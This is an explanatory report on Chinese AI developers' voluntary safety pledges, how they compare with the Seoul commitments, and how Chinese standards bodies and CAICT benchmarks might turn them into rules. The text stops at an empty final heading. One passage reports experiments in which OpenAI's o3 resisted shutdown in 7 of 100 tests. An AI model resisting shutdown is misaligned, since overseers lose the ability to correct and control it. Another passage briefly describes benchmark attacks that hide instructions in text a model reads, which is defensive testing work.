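# Chinese AI developers' frontier safety commitments and their path into international standards

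## Who makes AI safety promises and standards in China

Since 2024, Chinese companies that build large AI models have joined two sets of safety commitments. In May 2024, sixteen companies from around the world agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (the Seoul commitments). Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese company among them. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. In December 2026, DeepSeek published its own detailed policy on severe risks from its models. All of these documents are voluntary. Whether anything in them becomes a rule depends on a handful of Chinese ministries, committees and industry bodies, and on a system of technical standards, most of which are not binding.

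Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk that such models cause very large-scale harm through help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. DeepSeek's policy and EU rules use the term "systemic risk". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of six American developers, gives four criteria for frontier risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, a credible path leads to it, and it could happen too fast or be too permanent for anyone to respond. There is no agreed numerical threshold.

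A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for these risks and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023. Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. Meta, for example, starts from a threat scenario, such as someone making a biological weapon, and works out which abilities a model would need to make it possible, including "PhD level proficiency in biology." If a model has that ability, Meta rates the risk in the planned release as moderate, high or critical, and the rating can differ between a closed service and a model that anyone may download. If the remaining risk is too high, frameworks of this type call for stronger safeguards or a pause until the safeguards exist.

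### Pledge, policy, standard and law

A pledge is a promise that several companies make together, and nobody can fine a signatory for breaking it. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes pledges as a way to establish minimum shared practices and says they do not replace regulation. A company policy is one developer's own document, which is usually more specific than a pledge and which the developer can rewrite at will. A standard is a technical text, such as a test method or a list of requirements, that a recognised standards body adopts. A law or regulation binds everyone within its scope, and an agency can enforce it.

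Most standards start out voluntary and gain force when somebody with power over a company relies on them. Junhua Zhu of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs points to the most direct route, which is for a government to write the standard into legislation. A regulator can get much the same effect by testing against it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services and generative AI, runs a mandatory system of registration and pre-release testing for AI models. Technical standards describe the tests, so in practice they are hardly voluntary for a developer that needs to pass.

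Buyers can also give a voluntary standard practical force by asking suppliers to be assessed against it. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, describes one such standard in its *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026). A state institute had announced pilot assessments for it in the software, internet, finance and defence sectors, and SESEC told European firms to expect assessment requests from state-affiliated and large private customers. SESEC based this forecast on the path of earlier voluntary standards. When somebody sues over a harm, a court can also use a standard to judge whether the defendant took reasonable care.

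Pledges may also feed into law. In 2019 the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which later organised the 2024 domestic pledge, drafted a "joint pledge" on self-discipline. Singer traces China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that pledge and to related AIIA recommendations. The link may be looser than this suggests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, describes the 2019 text as a set of high-level principles, such as that AI should "enhance well-being", and a regulation needs much more than that. But the signatories also agreed to help write standards to put the principles into effect, which is a more concrete way for a pledge to lead to rules.

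### The industry ministry and the internet regulator

Two parts of the Chinese state carry out most of the work on AI safety standards, one centred on the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, or "the industry ministry") and the other on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry ministry | Promotes industrial uses of AI; co-signs the CAC's AI regulations | State Council, China's cabinet |
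| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Researches policy, tests models, drafts standards | Industry ministry |
| AIIA | Brings companies together; organises pledges | CAICT leads it, under the ministry's guidance |
| MIIT/TC1 | Writes the ministry's AI standards | Industry ministry |
| CAC | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | A Communist Party commission on cyberspace |
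| TC260 | Writes national cybersecurity standards, including those on AI safety | The national standards administration on paper; the CAC guides its AI safety work |
| SAC/TC28/SC42 | Writes general national AI standards | The national standards administration |

Most members of the AIIA are companies, as in a trade association, but much of its leadership comes from the state. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among 567 named members, but found that state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair seats. Four government agencies led the group that founded the alliance in 2017, and the alliance has helped steer subsidies to promising firms. So although an AIIA pledge has no legal force, a company that signs one is making a promise in front of officials who can affect its business.

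The CAC has more power over binding regulation. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, explains that the CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For years the CAC focused on political control of online content, but over roughly the past two years it and the bodies under it have taken up other risks, including loss of control over AI. The CAC can address these risks through TC260 without new legislation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that, since issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC has maintained its influence through TC260's documents and has not hurried to write more binding law.

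The two sides compete because their remits overlap. The industry ministry set up MIIT/TC1 in December 2024 with a remit that included AI risk management, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). People from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei joined the committee. TC260 then created a working group on AI safety, WG9, in March 2026. Two committees can therefore claim to define what a safe model is for the same developer, and the one whose standards companies follow gains influence over the industry.

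SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that the ministry's chief engineer called at the meeting for MIIT/TC1 to quickly become a leading standards organisation with international influence. SESEC saw possible competition between MIIT/TC1 and SAC/TC28/SC42, which already had more than 80 standards and a strong position in the matching international committee, ISO/IEC SC 42.

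In 2024 Chinese officials debated whether to create a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. They settled on an association of existing bodies, including CAICT. Sheehan was told that the association sits under the state planning agency, which would put it outside both the CAC and the industry ministry. He warns that outsiders find these rivalries very hard to understand and calls parts of his account informed speculation.

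The two camps overlap. The industry ministry (MIIT) and the CAC were among the agencies that jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national plan for AI standards. TC260's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT. Wei Kai of CAICT is secretary-general of MIIT/TC1 and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, a vice-chair of TC260's WG9. People who work on both sides can bring ideas from AIIA pledges to TC260.

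Sheehan's advice to American diplomats roughly reflects the current division of labour. He suggests they approach the CAC and its subordinate bodies about mandatory testing and standards for frontier models, and the ministry about real-world applications and industry standards.

### Kinds of Chinese standard

Mandatory national standards have the prefix GB (from *guobiao*, "national standard"), and companies within their scope must comply. One on labels for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. TC260 is preparing two more, one for chatbots that imitate human company and one for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, some participants objected that "intelligent agent" still has no clear definition and that binding rules could come too early.

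Recommended national standards have the prefix GB/T, where T stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"). They are voluntary unless a law or regulator relies on them, which happens often enough that the word "recommended" can mislead. *TC260 National AI Standards*, a compliance guide from the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four standards that define compliance for generative AI services in China, three of which are GB/T.

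Ministries issue industry standards ("sector standards" in SESEC's translation) for their own fields. MIIT/TC1 had issued 23 of these by April 2026 and had another 261 in early research or at the proposal stage, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*.

Industry associations and alliances issue group standards, also called association standards, which companies adopt voluntarily. A group standard can also come out of work on a more official standard. For example, the China Communications Standards Association runs a committee for early AI drafts. Some of these drafts will support the ministry's sector standards, and others will become the association's own standards.

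TC260 also issues technical documents and practice guides, which have less authority than a national standard, but it can publish them much faster. When an AI agent program called OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a first warning in February, and TC260 had released a draft practice guide by spring.

A TC260 practice guide can develop into a national standard. In November 2025, the CAC proposed a security label for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras. TC260's secretariat released a draft practice guide in March 2026 as the basis for testing the cameras, and a working group was already discussing a national standard based on it at a meeting that began on March 31. TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI also led to a national standard.

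### The developers and open weights

The six developers that matter most here are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent (Hunyuan), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax. Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai. All six have released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek made this approach famous with its R1 model in January 2025. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), by July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, had taken first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard.

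Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that most American firms charge for the use of their models to recover training costs. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* says that releasing a model for free can make an obscure Chinese lab known, though the lab may lose money. It also cites Moonshot technicians, met on a visit to China in May 2026, who said the research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of a closed model. Open release also benefits the Chinese state. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* observes that the open DeepSeek and Qwen models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

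Open release removes the easiest safeguards. A company that runs its model as a service can block a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded. The decision whether to publish is therefore the main safeguard. An open release also affects how other developers assess risk. Microsoft, for example, judges how much danger a new model adds by comparing it with the tools already available, including open-weight models.

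Beijing has so far accepted these risks. The day after the Kimi K3 release, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also warned about AI's advance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* suggests that the government may move to a graded system of control. New Chinese export controls on AI followed in the autumn, but a 29 October brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they were "not the end of open weight".

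## What the companies signed in Seoul and in Beijing

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before they refused to release it. The companies that signed the AIIA commitments seven months later made no such promise, although the two texts share much of their wording.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea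 governments, 2024) covers only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders could therefore argue that the commitments do not apply to it.

The signatories promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also endorse a list of existing good practices. They will red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), using both their own staff and outside testers. They will guard unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three "outcomes".

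Paragraphs I to V cover the first outcome, on managing risk. In paragraph I, companies agree to assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Where appropriate, they should also consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments.

In paragraph II, the central promise, each company commits to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also commits to explaining how it chose the thresholds, giving examples of situations that would cross them, and monitoring how close its models are to crossing them. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under paragraph III, the company explains which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds.

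In paragraph IV, companies commit to a procedure for models that reach a threshold. They will continue developing and deploying such a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, they will not develop or deploy the model. In paragraph V, they promise to keep improving in all these areas, to contribute to international standards on AI risk, and to take those standards into account.

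The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, in which companies agree to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, but they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

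Suppose a developer decides that a model would pose an intolerable risk if it could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The developer sets this as a threshold and tests each new model against it. It may still release a model that has this ability if it judges that filtering the model's answers or restricting who uses it reduces the risk enough. That is harder to achieve for an open-weight release, because neither safeguard covers downloaded copies.

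The nerve agent is an invented example, because the Seoul text refers only to "severe risks" and leaves each company to specify them. Governments gave some examples in a separate statement on the last day of the summit. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the international law firm Freshfields, reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU said severe risks might include helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. The ministers also set out to develop shared thresholds. Paragraph II of the companies' commitments asks them to consult their home governments where appropriate and to align their thresholds with agreements those governments have joined. China did not join the ministers' statement, so Zhipu had promised to set thresholds while its own government stayed out of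 the plan to agree common ones.

The duty to halt leaves much to the company, which sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the remaining risk. It can also change its whole approach later if it publicly explains why. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. In the same release, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds needed to be "interoperable" across companies and countries, though the commitments do not require companies to set the same ones.

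### Which Chinese companies joined in Seoul

The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies than Zhipu on the original list of signatories. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much the pledge would lose without them. He says the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but doesn't name them or explain why they didn't sign.

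Two of Singer's other remarks come closest to an explanation. He says China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before it joins the international one, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy at home. In 2023, for instance, Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. He also says red lines could look too restrictive to a government that wants to show it is embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He makes this second point to explain why the Chinese text differs from the Seoul one, and even for that purpose it is a conjecture.

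If the first remark is right, we would expect Chinese companies to have started joining the Seoul commitments after signing their own in December 2024. Singer, writing in January 2025, hoped they would do so at the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the British government added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list of signatories, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The two Chinese companies had those three days to meet the deadline for publishing a framework.

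The domestic pledge did not lead many Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek did not sign. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, puts the number of Seoul signatories at 20 as of September 2025. That equals the original sixteen plus the four from February, so no other company seems to have signed in the seven months after Paris.

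### The six AIIA clauses

CAICT drafted the Chinese pledge and issued it through the AIIA. Seventeen companies endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which calls it Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety up to then. The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), another English name for the AIIA, has a preamble and six clauses. In the preamble the companies promise to use safety and security "to support high-quality development", a standard phrase in Chinese economic policy.

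In clause I, each signatory agrees to put a named leader in charge of AI safety and security, set up specialist teams and manage risk throughout development and deployment. Each also agrees to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Seoul text has no promise about open source, and it covers weights only to protect unreleased ones from theft. The open-source phrase is the most relevant part of the Chinese pledge for companies that give their models away, but the word "appropriate" lets each company decide which measures to take.

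Clause II commits signatories to having red-teaming experts test models before each release or update. For large models, they will prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities suit a buyer who needs to know whether a model will misread a contract or suggest the wrong dose. Companies could also test whether a model would help with biological weapons, but the clause doesn't require it.

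The Chinese pledge covers information security in two clauses and in more detail than the Seoul one. In clause III, companies promise to detect data poisoning (the planting of false or harmful material in training data), encrypt customers' data, and stop models from leaking it. In clause IV, they promise to monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, stage regular mock attacks, and prepare an incident response plan that sets out who is accountable and what will change afterwards.

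Clause V covers transparency. Companies will disclose how they govern safety, describe their models' capabilities, areas of application and limitations, and tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. Clause VI commits them to safety research on new applications, in particular AI agents and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The risks it lists are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", the only phrase in the document that comes close to loss of control. The clause commits companies to studying such elements but does not specify what a company should do if it finds one in its own model.

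The list of signatories gives legal names, some of which are hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest", for example, is a literal rendering of DeepSeek's Chinese name, and Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax. Under their usual names, the seventeen are:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business);
- the model start-ups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu;
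- the older AI and security companies 360, Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime;
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, both state-owned.

All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed the Beijing pledge. Moonshot is on neither original list, but it may have signed the Beijing pledge since. According to CAICT, the number of signatories had risen from 17 to 22 by January 2026, but it does not name the five newcomers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Bengio, still puts the number of signatories at 17, China Daily reported.

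The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, released a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CAICT again led the work. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats the first five clauses almost unchanged and adds a seventh on international cooperation. In the new clause VI, companies promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios.

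AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the revised text as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. That is fair for misuse, which the new text covers more strongly. But the text is weaker on loss of control, because the drafters removed the list of risks in the old clause VI, which included "uncontrollable elements".

AI Frontiers also calls the revision a second round of commitments and notes that DeepSeek was absent. The published text names CnAISDA's members as the initiators but does not list company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence may mean very little.

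### Baselines and thresholds

The AIIA commitments come closest to setting a threshold in clause I, which refers to "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording of the July 2025 text, where clause I is almost the same, suggests that the commitment is no firmer than it sounds in English. In that text, the companies promise to set *anquan fengxian jixian* (安全风险基线), "safety risk baselines", that fit their "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which "realistic" translates loosely. A company's actual needs could easily include commercial ones.

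For the pledge, CAICT chose the word *jixian* (baseline) rather than *yuzhi* (阈值), the usual Chinese word for a threshold. Its 2026 report does use *yuzhi* in the Seoul sense, for the levels of ability at which AI could cause severe harm, when describing the work of METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT advises developers to fix a "safety baseline" at the design stage, so that the same safety requirements and entry criteria apply from research through to deployment. Baseline in this sense means a minimum set of precautions, rather than the maximum level of danger that a Seoul threshold sets.

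CAICT's usage isn't entirely consistent. It also mentions "baseline requirements" in its account of OpenAI's framework, which it describes as allowing deployment only of models rated medium risk or lower. A Chinese company could likewise make its own baseline a condition for release, but clause I doesn't require it to.

Neither the 2024 English text nor the 2025 Chinese text contains a promise to pause, withhold or withdraw a model. The closest provisions are the incident plans in clause IV, which apply to infrastructure after something has gone wrong.

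### How far the two texts converge

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general, with extra testing priorities for large ones |
| Risks named | "Severe risks"; each company supplies its own examples | Data poisoning, data leaks, weak infrastructure, bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" |
| Thresholds | Each company sets them, explains them and checks its models against them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
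| Duty to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Outside testing | External red-teaming; results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | Expert red-teaming, with no mention of outside testers |
| Open weights | Protection of unreleased weights only | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then reports on how the company carries it out | Safety measures, model limits and potential risks; no framework and no deadline |
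| Enforcement | None | None |

Singer argues that the two pledges converge and that the Seoul pledge directly inspired the Chinese one. He points to their similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and to wording that is sometimes identical. AI Frontiers also finds that the Chinese pledge closely resembles the Seoul pledge.

The wording of the two texts matches in places. Seoul signatories will report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and AIIA signatories its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to research AI's risks and to build AI that helps with major problems facing the world or society. These matches come mostly from the list of good practices at the start of the Seoul text. According to the UK government, the Seoul commitments built on earlier documents such as the American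 voluntary commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, so some of the shared phrases may simply be common in such pledges. Given the timing, the Seoul text probably did influence CAICT's drafters, but the similar phrasing is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

The Chinese pledge has rough equivalents of the Seoul commitments' general duties to assess risk over a model's life, assign responsibility and give the public some information. It has no equivalent of paragraphs II to IV, which contain the thresholds, the plan for staying within them and the duty to halt. Singer writes that the Seoul commitments are "fundamentally focused on establishing redlines". If so, the Chinese companies adopted most of the surrounding practices but left out the main point. Singer's word "converge" fits how companies prepare for a release, but not when they should call one off. Concordia AI says more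 carefully that Seoul places "greater emphasis" on critical risk thresholds, but even this understates the difference, because the Chinese pledge has none.

The missing paragraphs matter because once a company publishes a threshold, journalists, researchers and rival companies can ask whether a given model has crossed it. Under the AIIA text, they can ask whether a company has a safety team and has run tests, but a company can truthfully answer yes to both and then release a very dangerous model. The omission matters somewhat less because Seoul signatories judge their own models and nobody can punish them for judging leniently. Chinese companies also face an outside check that most Seoul signatories did not face at home in 2024, since the CAC can keep a public AI service off the market until it passes the required tests.

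The gap doesn't come from ignorance of the risks, at least not any more. CAICT's 2026 report describes experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 out of 100 tests, and warns that future systems may not share basic human interests. The same report welcomes a worldwide shift of attention from large-scale risks to the risks that hold back industrial use of AI. A pledge written with that priority would naturally emphasize testing in hospitals and banks. The report also summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the duty to halt. If CAICT's staff read the Seoul text that way in 2024, they may have thought they were matching it more closely than they were.

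### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists usually distinguish. They use "safety" to mean preventing an AI system from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, and "security" to mean protecting a system and its data from attackers. Translators of *anquan* have to choose one of the English words or use both.

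Translators have rendered the Chinese word *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the AIIA's earlier pledge, drafted that year, uses the phrase "secure/safe and controllable". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese national standard in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The standard's English title there includes both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety", and the Chinese uses *anquan* for both. CAICT's 2024 pledge became known in English as the "Safety Commitments" and its 2025 pledge as the "Security and Safety Commitments Framework", but both Chinese titles use *anquan*.

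The distinction between "safety" and "security" can also be lost in translation from English to Chinese. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which many observers took as a change of priorities. Both names are usually translated the same way in Chinese, so when CAICT reported the change in Chinese, it had to print the new name in English to show the difference.

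The English title "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" therefore makes the Chinese pledge look more like a frontier safety document than it is. Two of its six clauses, on data and infrastructure, are about security in the narrow English sense. In clause I, a company promises an *anquan* team, and an existing cybersecurity department with some added duties might satisfy that. *Anquan* also covers what a model is allowed to say. The AIIA runs a benchmark called AI Safety Benchmark in English, which CAICT says was originally meant to test content, data and ethics to help companies stay within the "red lines" of compliance. Those red lines are legal limits on a product's behaviour, whereas METR's head, Beth Barnes, used the term at Seoul for the point at which AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous to the public.

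The "baselines" in clause I are open to the same range of readings. One signatory could set a baseline for hacking attempts, another for banned political content and a third for help with biological weapons, and each would keep the promise as written. But a company or regulator could also bring loss of control under an *anquan* rule without new vocabulary.

Safety and security also overlap in the Seoul text. Its signatories promise "safety and security-related" safeguards, including against the theft of model weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's controls. The Seoul text ties those measures to severe risks and a threshold, whereas readers of the AIIA text have to work out from each clause what the company is protecting, and from whom.

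Some other translation choices also seem aimed at foreign readers. In the Chinese preamble of the CnAISDA text, companies call self-discipline a key to winning the trust of "society" (社会信任), but in the official English version next to it, they hope to win the trust of "the international community".

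## How the pledges were followed up and who kept them

In July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed the AIIA commitments, eighteen companies published accounts of how they were keeping them. CAICT hosts the accounts on its website and counts 43 "typical practices" across the pledge's six clauses. The companies described how they organise their safety teams, manage risk, red-team their models and respond to emergencies. The accounts also include "safety risk baselines", which clause I asks signatories to set.

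Forty-three practices is not many for eighteen companies and six clauses. If each practice belongs to one clause, at most five companies can have offered something for every clause. The companies also chose what to write about, so one could describe its most careful red-teaming exercise and leave out the models it had released without any. The baselines would be the most useful to compare, because they would show whether any signatory had turned clause I's vague wording into a real limit on what it releases, but CAICT's summary gives no example of one. It also doesn't name the eighteen companies.

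At least one of the 18 companies that took part in the disclosures was not among the original 17 signatories. At least four of the 22 companies that had signed by January 2026 did not take part, though some of those may have signed only after July.

Nobody seems to have checked the accounts independently. In January 2026 CAICT was still recommending that the industry use testing and outside partners, partly to make sure that what companies disclose is true. It was also leading work on an industry standard for AI risk management, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. These requirements cover much the same ground as clause I, but an auditor could check a company against a standard far more easily than against the pledge.

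### The disputed second round

AI Frontiers described CnAISDA's revised pledge of July 2025 as a second round from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A reader commented under the article that this was "highly misleading". According to the reader, the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, which companies naturally had not signed yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the first pledge.

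CAICT's own announcement doesn't fully support either side. The text it published is a pledge rather than a work plan, and those making it promise to treat it as a code of conduct. But the people who launched it came from research institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it lists no companies as signatories. The only work plan is one sentence near the end, where CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing to put the new text into practice.

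CAICT probably meant the companies that had signed in December 2024 and expected them to continue under the revised text. If so, DeepSeek did not need to sign anything in July, and its absence is not evidence that it was withdrawing from its commitments. It is plausible that DeepSeek, as an original signatory, took part in the July disclosures, but CAICT's report does not name the companies that did.

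### New promises on agents

In early February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI credits these commitments to the AIIA but does not name the companies. Official warnings about the agent program OpenClaw began around the same time, on 5 February. The AIIA then turned to the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practices and testing security.

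Neither CAICT's January 2026 report nor Concordia AI's account of the following months mentions a second set of company disclosures under the original pledge. The July 2025 round may have been the only one, even though the AIIA has collected new pledges.

### What CAICT's benchmark tests

CAICT also tests models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' descriptions of their own work. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 through the AIIA, with more than 30 other organisations. Testers question a model and try to trick it into giving harmful answers, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads. CAICT says the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. The items cover some 30 types of problem.

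Companies volunteer for the tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, explains that companies register their products for the 2026 round, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results. A company with a weak model therefore has good reason not to register. Ding picked out tests of coding models, model-building platforms, AI smartphones and agents, as well as one of how much coding a system can do autonomously. None of these clearly tests whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would escape human control.

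The benchmark does include such risks on paper. Version 2.0, which CAICT released on 10 February 2026, adds a "frontier safety" category for self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as categories for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. But according to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of this, and it is unclear when CAICT will test for the frontier risks and publish the results. The precedent isn't encouraging, since the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only part of the original 2024 framework, namely hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models.

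The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This pattern could easily arise if a developer has concentrated on filtering what a model writes.

### Whether the results name companies

CAICT reports fairly little about individual companies, as in its July 2025 tests of coding models. It builds these tests from real open-source code and adds disguised malicious requests. Of its published results, these come closest to a frontier test, because a model that writes harmful code on request could help with cyberattacks. ChinAI reports that CAICT tested fifteen models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the fifteen high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

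CAICT anonymised most of its results, so outsiders can't look up a particular model. Eleven of the fifteen models were rated medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be among the eleven. But the two high-risk models could belong to any of the three companies.

Not all the results are anonymous. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT named DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It did not name the "domestic reasoning large model" whose rate of harmful answers tripled under attack.

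Anonymous results can help a developer, who presumably learns how its own model did, but they are much less useful to everyone else. A hospital choosing between models can ask a supplier for its certificate, but it can't see which competitors did badly or never entered. The public can't use the results to check whether a signatory has kept its promise to test models before release.

### The industry ministry's new benchmark

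In July 2026, five months after CAICT overhauled its benchmark, a second institute under the industry ministry started work on its own. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre published a notice on 13 July to recruit companies and experts. The centre said that current frameworks did not meet safety governance needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance.

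The new benchmark will rate generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find failures). It says it is targeting hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

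None of the newer benchmark's six headings is about frontier risk, so it looks narrower in this respect than CAICT's version 2.0. Some of its 31 risks may still concern weapons or loss of control, and "value alignment" could be read broadly enough to include loss of control. Unless the two institutes coordinate, companies may be able to choose the test that suits them.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

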